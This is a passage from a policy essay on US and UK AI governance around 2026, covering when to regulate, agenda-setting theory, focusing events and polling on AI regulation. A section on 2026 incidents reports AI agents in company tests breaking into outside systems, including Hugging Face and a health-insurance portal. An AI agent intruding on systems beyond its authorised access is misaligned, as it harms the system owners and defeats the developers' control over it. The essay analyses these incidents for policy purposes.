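| 50% | More than 90% of the time |

Officials can cite serious work to support either waiting (Narayanan and Kapoor) or acting (Barnett). So when a government says that the science is uncertain, that may be its real reason for waiting, or it may have chosen the experts who support a decision it made for the sake of the industry or the race with China. Its actions while it waits are better evidence of its motives than the reason it gives.

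### Waiting with preparation

A government that waits can still prepare, so that late action is more likely to succeed. Suppose that in the original example, late action works only half the time without preparation. Waiting then costs 12, compared with 10 for acting now. If the government spends 1 on preparation and this raises the success rate to 90%, waiting costs 5 in total, which makes it the best of the three choices.

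*Radical Optionality*, a proposal also on LawAI's website, argues for this kind of preparation because there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and profound uncertainty about what the systems will do. It says that delay is risky too, so it recommends building the institutions that governments would need in many different scenarios.

People who disagree on most other questions about AI support some of the same preparations. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government as "no regret" policies, which help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Barnett also wants whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents. They disagree about hardware. Barnett would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and require new chips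 to report their location, while Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available for defence.

Uncertainty about the gravest risks is therefore a reasonable explanation for why the US has no licensing system, but a poor one for why it has no federal disclosure duty. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the government's work on resilience underwhelming. They say it has taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, where the two camps agree. They blame accumulated veto points and cumbersome procedures.

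Washington has made some preparations. Its export controls help it keep track of advanced chips, and CAISI gives it some knowledge of frontier models. But CAISI's small budget and its decision to stop publishing assessments are hard to reconcile with a strategy of waiting for better evidence. The thresholds in the White House's framework for reviewing models are also secret, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would persuade it to adopt binding rules.

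Britain could probably recognise a serious danger sooner than most governments because it has the AI Security Institute. But unless ministers could use existing emergency powers, Parliament would have to start legislating after the warning, and the pacing problem could use up the time the institute had gained. The EU has more options, since the Commission can already have a model withdrawn.

The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend models would work in a similar way, since officials could use it only once a catastrophe seemed imminent. People who oppose strict rules because the danger is uncertain have some reason to support such a standby power. Their best reason to oppose it is that officials might use it too readily. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that emergency controls on AI would permanently expand what governments can stop people from building and publishing. A narrow legal test, short time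 limits and quick court review would reduce that risk, though each would also make it harder to act on an early warning.

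## How AI reaches the political agenda and drops off it

Officials can weigh the case for waiting only after they notice a problem, and they have time for very few of the problems people bring to them. Agenda-setting determines which problems get their serious attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, which contains the subjects officials are paying attention to, from the much shorter decision agenda, which contains those they are about to act on. Advanced AI is now clearly on the governmental agenda in Washington, but it has been slow to reach the decision agenda.

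### Streams, cycles and non-decisions

Kingdon based his account on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Officials notice problems through statistics, crises and complaints. Specialists work on proposals for years, and drop those that seem unworkable or too expensive. Elections, new office-holders and the public mood determine what politicians will support. When these three "streams" meet, they open what Kingdon called a policy window, and a law becomes likely if someone uses it to attach a proposal to a current problem. Windows close quickly, often because the crisis passes or officials feel they have already done something.

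This account is hard to refute, because after any failure one can say that the streams had not met. It is more useful when we can observe each stream separately, for example by checking the date of an election or of a bill's first draft.

The economist Anthony Downs was more interested in why attention fades. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), he argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even if the issue is important and unsolved. He described five stages of public attention.

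1. Experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes their attention.
5. The issue gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes created earlier usually survive.

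AI seems to have gone through much of this cycle once already. In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's head, Sam Altman, urged a Senate panel to create a licensing agency. Senate leader Chuck Schumer held nine forums on AI that autumn, and Britain hosted its summit at Bletchley Park. Congress passed no law on frontier models, and at the Paris summit in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The British and American testing institutes, both created in 2023, survived. The change of president explains Washington's loss of interest at least as well as boredom does.

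According to Downs, an issue is likely to go through the cycle if only a minority suffers from the problem, if its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if it isn't exciting or no longer is. Loss of control over AI fits the first two conditions, since few people have suffered from it so far, while millions use chatbots and own shares in AI companies. But it fits the third badly, because new models and incidents keep the subject exciting. Attention to AI may therefore last longer than attention to most issues.

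Downs relied on his own impressions, so Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the pattern in the 2,071 times the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where they could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards, so a burst of attention has some lasting effect. Of the 33 changes in environmental policy, Downs's own example, 22 came in the 1970s or shortly after. Peters and Hogwood admit that a reorganisation may change only the organisation chart. An agency can also survive without being effective, as the American testing centre's small budget shows.

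Kingdon and Downs mainly explain what happens to problems that people are already discussing. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz wrote about grievances that never become issues. Powerful groups can limit decisions to what they called "safe" issues, because accepted values and procedures discourage people from raising others. In one of their examples, school administrators in a small town had serious complaints. The town's leaders held rural values and settled everything by unanimous vote, so the administrators expected to lose and kept quiet, and no one had to reject their demands.

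This idea doesn't cover a government that considers a rule and rejects it. Bachrach and Baratz distinguished non-decisions from decisions not to act, and Trump's open opposition to regulation is the second kind. The choice of topics in the White House's March 2026 legislative framework is closer to what they had in mind. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) summarises the framework as calling on Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. That summary doesn't include losing control of AI. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the framework. If they limited their proposals to its topics, Congress could pass a substantial AI law that leaves out the gravest risks.

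Bachrach and Baratz also expected that when a suppressed issue surfaced, the people who had benefited from its absence would fight it openly. The White House's letter against Utah's transparency bill and the campaign against Alex Bores fit that expectation well.

### When an event changes the law

Many people expect a disaster to push AI onto the decision agenda. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that these effects differ greatly.

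In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, so it had proposals ready, and television showed the damage every night. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 also got enormous attention, but well-organised supporters and opponents of nuclear power disagreed about what it proved, and Congress changed much less. After earthquakes, engineers and scientists pressed for better preparation. Hurricanes, which had no comparable group of experts pressing for change, led to less reform.

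An event helps campaigners because people judge existing policy more harshly once they pay attention to it, and because the policy's defenders have little time to prepare their explanation. But Birkland (1998) observed in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that groups then try to expand or contain the issue. A new law is most likely if the public can see the harm, existing policy looks responsible for it, an organised group has a workable proposal, and opponents can't contain the issue.

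### From Hugging Face to December

Several AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other people's systems in 2026. During an internal OpenAI test in July, agents built on the company's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents also got into a government data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

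The first bills came quickly. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require certain companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the department order them to use it. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presented the bill as a response to the attack, but two days is very little time to write such a bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, had grown out of a draft from June. This fits Kingdon's argument that proposals often exist before the problem that makes them popular.

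Progress then slowed. In mid-September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed a wider probe of AI companies, but Axios reported that the probe began before OpenAI's disclosure, so it can't have been a response to it.

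Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on their own safety bill. Citing people familiar with the talks, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the main reason was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned about the dangers of AI. Thune's interest mattered more than most because he was then Senate majority leader. The resignation apparently did more than a cyberattack to move these senators. An intrusion into a software platform is harder to understand than a person giving up a well-paid job to warn about a danger, and easier to dismiss as a technical fault.

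At the end of September, the companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and report the causes to Congress. It could help turn an incident into a specific proposal, but it has no formal power over the companies.

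By early December Lieu's bill was still in committee, and Congress had imposed no new binding safety duties on frontier developers. AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Legislators had not settled whether it should override state laws, or whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI. In October the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had declined to rule out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Such disputes can delay AI regulation even if nobody opposes it.

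Kingdon's account fits this pattern best. The problem and the proposals already existed in July, but Republicans controlled Congress and the president opposed binding rules. The election has since partly opened the policy window. If Congress still passes nothing in 2027, the likely reasons are Trump's veto and the dispute over state laws, both part of Kingdon's politics stream.

Birkland's work helps explain why the incidents did not overcome that opposition. Few people could see anyone harmed, and the event could be interpreted in more than one way. OpenAI explained that the attack happened during an evaluation that prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation". This was relevant, but it also makes the attack look like a laboratory accident instead of a sign that companies can't control their models.

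Downs's account has fit events less well so far. Four and a half months after the disclosure, attention had not faded. AI had been a major issue in the November elections, Senator Bernie Sanders was calling AI development a national emergency, and a new group called Irreplaceable had just launched a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. But Congress has barely begun to discuss what strict rules would cost. Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market, so Downs's third stage could still come if investors react badly to a serious bill.

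### Chips, children and power bills

An "AI" item on the agenda can concern many different subjects. In early December Congress was questioning Jensen Huang of Nvidia about his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The scandal gave new force to existing bills that would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Kingdon noted that some windows open on a schedule, and this bill is an example. The chip restrictions were already drafted. Safety duties for frontier developers also had sponsors from both parties, but legislators still disagreed about what the law should contain.

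Other AI issues also compete for legislators' time, and they differ in who suffers and who can respond.

| Issue | Who suffers now | Who can act | Action by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Neighbours and electricity customers | Cities, counties, states, energy regulators | Voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict them |
| Child safety and deepfakes | Identifiable victims and their families | Congress, states, courts | Take It Down Act and California's companion chatbot law, both from 2025 |
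| Jobs | Workers, although the cause is often disputed | Congress and states | Mostly proposals |
| Loss of control | Few people so far | National governments, perhaps only together | Federal bills and a voluntary accord; disclosure laws in a few states |

Deepfakes reach the decision agenda easily because a victim can testify about a specific image, and hardly anyone defends the conduct. Legislators can also define the offense without knowing how the model works. Some governments abroad temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok over sexual images. Job losses affect far more people, but a worker who isn't hired can rarely show that AI was the reason, and no single rule would obviously solve the problem.

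Data centres are the clearest example of how much it matters to have a local authority with the power to act. A company that wants to build one usually needs permits, suitably zoned land, a grid connection and often a lot of water. Local officials have controlled land use for about a century and can refuse a project without knowing anything about AI. Neighbours can easily see the harm, and in places with ballot measures, voters can bypass the officials.

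Political delay also restrains data centres but not frontier models. A company generally can't build a data centre until the city council approves its application, but it can continue to train and release models if Congress does nothing.

State and federal politicians have begun to respond too. A video caption accompanying Baeza Garcia's report refers to a one-year ban on AI construction by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. In the US Senate, a bill that would direct energy regulators to protect customers from the costs of data centres advanced by 73 votes to 25 on 9 November, according to Crowell & Moring. It still needed a final vote. The bill also changes federal permitting in general, so some of the 73 senators may have cared more about faster construction than about restraining data centres.

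A local restriction on data centres does little directly to prevent loss of control of AI, since a company can build elsewhere. It may still help people who worry about that risk, because a campaign that starts with noise and electricity bills can introduce voters to other objections. William Lawrence, whom a Michigan district has just elected to Congress, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause in AI development. The risk for safety campaigners is that legislators will satisfy these voters with cheaper electricity and not regulate the models.

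### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics fear that discussion of catastrophe takes attention from the harms people already suffer. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes from the headline of a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*: "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Critics also say the focus on speculative dangers suits technology companies, which would rather discuss future machines than their current products.

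*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause different outcomes and, in the later experiments, how serious those outcomes would be.

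As expected, the existential headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones throughout.

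One result somewhat supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and they found no such effect in the larger third experiment.

Reading five headlines once is also different from years of news coverage. And although a person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, a Senate committee that spends a morning on one can't spend it on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. A better test would compare how much time committees spend on present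 harms before and after their interest in catastrophic risks increases. Congress has legislated on intimate deepfakes but not on loss of control, which so far gives the critics little support.

### If a disaster forces action

Chesterman and Chatham House both thought that serious international cooperation might have to wait for a disaster. The incidents of 2026 don't refute them, because none was a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima or even the Exxon Valdez. A catastrophe that killed many people could probably overcome opposition that the attack on Hugging Face did not. But a law that Congress passes in a panic may be badly written or aimed at the wrong danger.

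In 1991, for example, Britain's Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act within about two months of several savage attacks, including one on a six-year-old girl. The Act banned certain types of dog, chiefly pit bull terriers, and critics have complained ever since that it bans dogs based on their appearance instead of their behaviour or their owners. Legislators hurrying to pass an AI law could easily make the same mistake by regulating whatever kind of model caused the last disaster.

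Lieu's bill already shows how this can happen, because it covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might not have covered the attack that made the bill well known. There is a sensible reason to exempt tests, since companies should be able to look for dangerous behaviour without reporting every instance they find as an incident. But the exemption should end once a model reaches a real company's computers.

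The bill's financial threshold has a similar problem. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, it would exclude a new model in its first months on the market, when its makers and users know least about it, unless the law counted the model and its predecessors as one system.

Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, has a different answer to the danger of hurried law. He told AP that a halt to frontier development would give Congress time to write good legislation. This would help if the halt came first, but a compulsory halt would itself need a law, with far larger consequences than most bills now before Congress.

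Careful drafting before a disaster is easier to achieve. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act after a disaster, but it had years of earlier bills to work from. One amendment would fix the testing exemption in Lieu's bill while the committee has time to read it. Preparation would help less if the disaster involved a Chinese model, because Congress could pass the chip controls it has already drafted without adding any rules for American developers.

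## What the public wants and how much it weighs

Congress might regulate AI without waiting for a disaster if enough voters demanded rules and punished politicians who refused. In 2026 polls, large majorities of Americans favoured regulation, but these polls can mix up four things that carry different weight in politics.

- Preference is the side a person takes, for or against a rule.
- Intensity is how strongly the person holds that view.
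- Salience is how much the issue matters to the person compared with other issues.
- Knowledge is what the person knows about AI and about how the rule would work.

A voter can strongly favour safety tests for frontier models without knowing what the tests involve, and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. A politician who expects this can ignore the voter's opinion on AI at little risk.

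### Majorities in both parties

The table of American polls draws on Reuters, AP, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Fox News (2026), AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group that favours stricter rules.

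| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October; 3,526 registered voters | Stricter government regulation of AI | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Annenberg, first wave | 17 February–20 March; 1,330 adults | Has government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% "too little", 8% "too much" |
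| Annenberg, second wave | 16 June–19 July; 1,320 adults | The same | 68% "too little", 8% "too much" |
| Fox News | 15–18 May; 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% the public, 19% innovation |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
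| Verasight | 18–19 June; 1,690 adults | Compulsory disclosure of safety tests | 89% in favour |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September; 1,202 adults | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% in favour |

Majorities of both parties want more regulation, but the Democratic majority is larger. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share who thought government had done too little went from 53% in the spring to 58% in the summer among Republicans, and from 77% to 80% among Democrats. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

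Many people also take the gravest risks seriously. In the Reuters poll, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. The figure was about the same in August 2025, so a year of hacking incidents and warnings from researchers had little effect on it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half consider competition with China as important, according to AP. Competition with China is the administration's main argument against regulation, but it evidently matters to far fewer people than the fears it is supposed to outweigh.

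Poll answers can change a lot depending on the alternatives offered. In an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 people, respondents preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Supporters and opponents of a halt can therefore both cite the poll. Support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards instead of one with no AI-specific rules.

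The institute's wording also made standards easy to choose. The question described standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility with users. The 78% figure is therefore stronger evidence that few people want AI left unregulated than that most would support a particular bill.

A similar problem affects international comparisons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey by Ipsos and Google in which 58% of people across many countries put advancing science and medicine through AI innovation first, while 41% put protecting affected industries through regulation first. The Fox News poll offered a similar choice, but a huge majority put protecting the public first. The surveys covered different people, but protecting "the public" also sounds much better than protecting "industries", and Google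 has an interest in the answer.

### Little confidence in the regulator

Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it can. In a January poll of 1,005 registered voters by Fox News (2026), 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in earlier polls since 2023. In May, 77% of voters considered regulation extremely or very urgent. If both figures describe the same electorate, at least 40% of voters think regulation is urgent but doubt that the government can do it properly.

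Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in the spring of 2025. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 39% in Britain, 81% in Singapore and 54% on average. But in a Pew survey that same spring, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, as Stanford HAI notes.

These opinions are compatible, since someone can support food safety laws and have a low opinion of the inspectors. But they make regulation less rewarding for politicians, who may get little credit for a law that voters expect to fail, and they could lead a government to offer something weaker. The Reuters/Ipsos poll began the day after the companies signed the White House Accord, and 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, said the administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough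 or at all. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell whether the Accord reassured anyone.

### How much AI mattered to voters

AI can look like a major or a trivial issue depending on how pollsters measure salience. The next table adds results from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and Mills' *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

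| What people did | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judged whether data centres were a factor in their vote | CBS News exit poll | A major factor for over half of voters |
| Rated the importance of separate issues | Gallup, 1–19 October, registered voters | Data-centre construction "extremely important" to 30%; the situation in Iran to 47% |
| Named several of their most important issues | AP-NORC, 8–12 October, 1,119 adults | Economy 85%, cost of living 84%, health care 69%, Iran war 64%, AI 35% |
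| Said what drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | AI 1%, the lowest of any option |

The AP-NORC percentages add up to 337%, so people named more than three issues each on average. Someone could name AI among them and still tell Cygnal that the economy decided their vote. Cygnal is a Republican firm, and Republicans might prefer to think that AI didn't hurt them. However, larger surveys also put other issues first. Most of the roughly 80,000 voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

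Suppose 1% of voters choose a candidate based on AI policy, and 80% of them choose the one who favours regulation. That candidate gains 0.8 percentage points and the opponent gains 0.2, so the margin moves by 0.6 points. A shift that small could decide a few very close seats, but most members of Congress have no reason to fear it.

When Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In the same poll, people strongly favoured restraint but gave the issue almost no weight.

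### Did AI change votes in November?

The CBS News exit poll supports both sides of this dispute. Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so the issue mattered less to them than their party.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues that AI may have contributed to the Democrats' victory. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Among these opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Much of that gap arises because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, but opponents still leaned towards Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

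People may instead choose a Democrat first and then adopt the candidate's view of data centres. Dislike of Trump, who strongly supported data centres, could also lead people both to favour a Democrat and to oppose data centres. Interviewing the same voters before and after their candidates took up the issue would help separate these explanations.

Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, makes a stronger claim based on an exit poll by Hart Research. It says that voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centres by 21 points on Election Day, although neither party had an advantage in August. Democrats advertised heavily on the subject between those dates. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) cautions that nobody independent had reviewed the findings. Even if they are accurate, voters' preference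 for a party on this issue may not have decided their vote.

Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters want, because people vote on the issue itself. Opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures against development and rejected 13 that would have supported it, Mills reports. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said the places that passed restrictions differed little in party loyalty.

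A ballot measure removes the problem of salience because, among those who vote, someone who cares slightly about data centres counts as much as someone who cares about nothing else. Neither has to abandon their party to vote on the issue. The United States has no national referendum, so Americans cannot vote on frontier models in the same way.

These votes are also weak evidence of attitudes to loss of control. When people in the August survey explained their views of data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, but only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, told Newsweek's panel that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about one particular thing AI had done. Such voters may welcome almost any restriction, so they give Congress little guidance about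 which one to pass.

### Why a large majority can be weak

Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost any reasonable statement, a habit called agreement bias. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described an experiment that asked people about the causes of crime. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, while 57% of another group agreed with the opposite statement. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have been ready to agree with either statement.

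The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed with three statements about controlling advanced AI. Between 82% and 86% agreed with each, including 86% who wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support ranged from 59% to 78% in its other questions about federal oversight, which asked people to choose between policies or to support or oppose one. These questions also covered different subjects, so agreement bias may explain only part of the gap. A better test would give half the respondents the opposite statement, for example that an off switch would be too easy to abuse.

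People also give opinions on subjects they have never thought about. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business looked as if a small minority held firm views and everyone else answered almost at random. George Bishop and colleagues later asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and roughly a third gave an opinion.

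Some answers about AI look similarly uninformed. Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, but 33% were unsure whether federal or state government should take the lead. In a 2025 survey cited by Stanford HAI, more than a third of Americans were unsure whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough. People find it easier to say that there should be more regulation than to say who should do it or how much is enough.

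But opinions on AI are more stable than those in Converse's bleakest example. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both waves and calculated the correlation between their answers (1 is perfect, 0 is none). It was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI, so their opinions were almost as consistent as their reports of their own recent behaviour. The correlation was lower for opinion on local data centres, at 0.55, but opposition rose from 49% to 61% between the waves, so some people had probably changed their minds. Annenberg did not publish a correlation for the question about regulation.

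Averages can be meaningful even when individual answers are unreliable. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that random errors tend to cancel out across a large sample. If some people wrongly answer "too little" and equally many wrongly answer "too much", the balance of opinion is still right. The errors don't cancel if the wording pushes everyone in the same direction. Because the results are consistent across pollsters, it is very likely that most Americans want more regulation, but the polls are much less reliable on whether Americans want licences or audits.

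Few pollsters ask whether people would accept a downside to regulation. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development, and 86% still supported independent standards. But AP-NORC found in the same week that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, so many people probably regarded slower development as a benefit. A harder question would be whether they would accept a more expensive chatbot, a worse return on their pension or a smaller American lead over China.

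Strong poll answers don't show how much people would sacrifice for a policy. In the Verasight poll, 55% strongly supported disclosure of safety tests, but choosing "strongly" didn't require them to do anything more. Companies can show how much the issue matters to them by hiring lobbyists. Most citizens never attend a hearing or write to a legislator about AI, and those who do are likely to live near a planned data centre.

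Voters who do care also need to know which party to reward. AP-NORC found that four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points for immigration, inflation and the economy.

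A party that made AI regulation its own issue would have more reason to keep its promises, but the other party's voters might then turn against regulation. Democrats still need Republican support to pass a federal law, so they could win elections by campaigning on AI and make the rules they promised harder to pass.

### Whether policy follows opinion

Suppose most voters do have a real and lasting preference for regulation. Political scientists still disagree about how much difference it would make.

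In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 changes to American policy proposed from 1981 to 2002. For each, they estimated support among median-income Americans and among those richer than 90% of the population, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. Even when four in five Americans supported a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. After accounting for the views of the affluent and the interest groups, Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect.

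Critics have shown that this result, widely quoted as proof that ordinary Americans have no influence, is much less certain. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir found that the method tends to underestimate average citizens' influence by a wide margin. One reason is that rich and middle-income people usually agree, which makes it hard to separate their effects. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that on the 185 proposals where majorities of the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%.

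Gilens and Page could reply that people have little power if they get what they want only when richer people want it too. But this doesn't explain inaction on AI well, because better-off Americans also favour regulation. In the 2025 survey cited by Stanford HAI, 44% of people with incomes of $100,000 or more feared that federal regulation would not go far enough, compared with 35% of those with incomes below $30,000. If money is blocking regulation, it is probably the money of organised companies and a few very large investors. The survey can't be used to measure those investors' views, because it groups them with everyone else who has an income of $100,000 or more.

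Gilens and Page also found that the American system strongly favours the status quo. That finding fits AI better, since opponents have several chances to block a bill even when an 89% majority supports disclosure.

Christopher Wlezien had earlier proposed a more dynamic account in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. In Wlezien's model, the public likewise asks for more or less policy depending on how much there already is. He expressed this as

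$$R = P^* - P,$$

where $P^*$ is the level of policy people want, $P$ is the current level, and $R$ is how much more they want. Suppose the average person would like regulation at level 6 on a ten-point scale and the law provides level 2. $R$ is then 4. If Congress raises the law to level 5, $R$ falls to 1, even though nobody has changed their mind about the ideal level. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on government spending, especially on defence.

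Annenberg's question about whether government has done "too little" measures something close to $R$. The answers hardly changed between spring and summer, as the model would predict, since Congress had passed no new law on frontier models. The answers don't show how far people want the government to go, because someone who wants companies to publish safety plans and someone who wants to ban superintelligence would both answer "too little".

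For the thermostat to work, people must notice changes in policy and politicians must respond to demand. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the share answering "too little" fell over the following year, that would suggest the public was paying attention to the law. If the share stayed the same, people might not have noticed, or might want something much stronger. The model also implies a risk for safety campaigners, which is that a weak but well-publicized law could reduce demand for a stronger one, because people's estimate of $P$ would rise more than $P$ itself.

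### Has AI left quiet politics?

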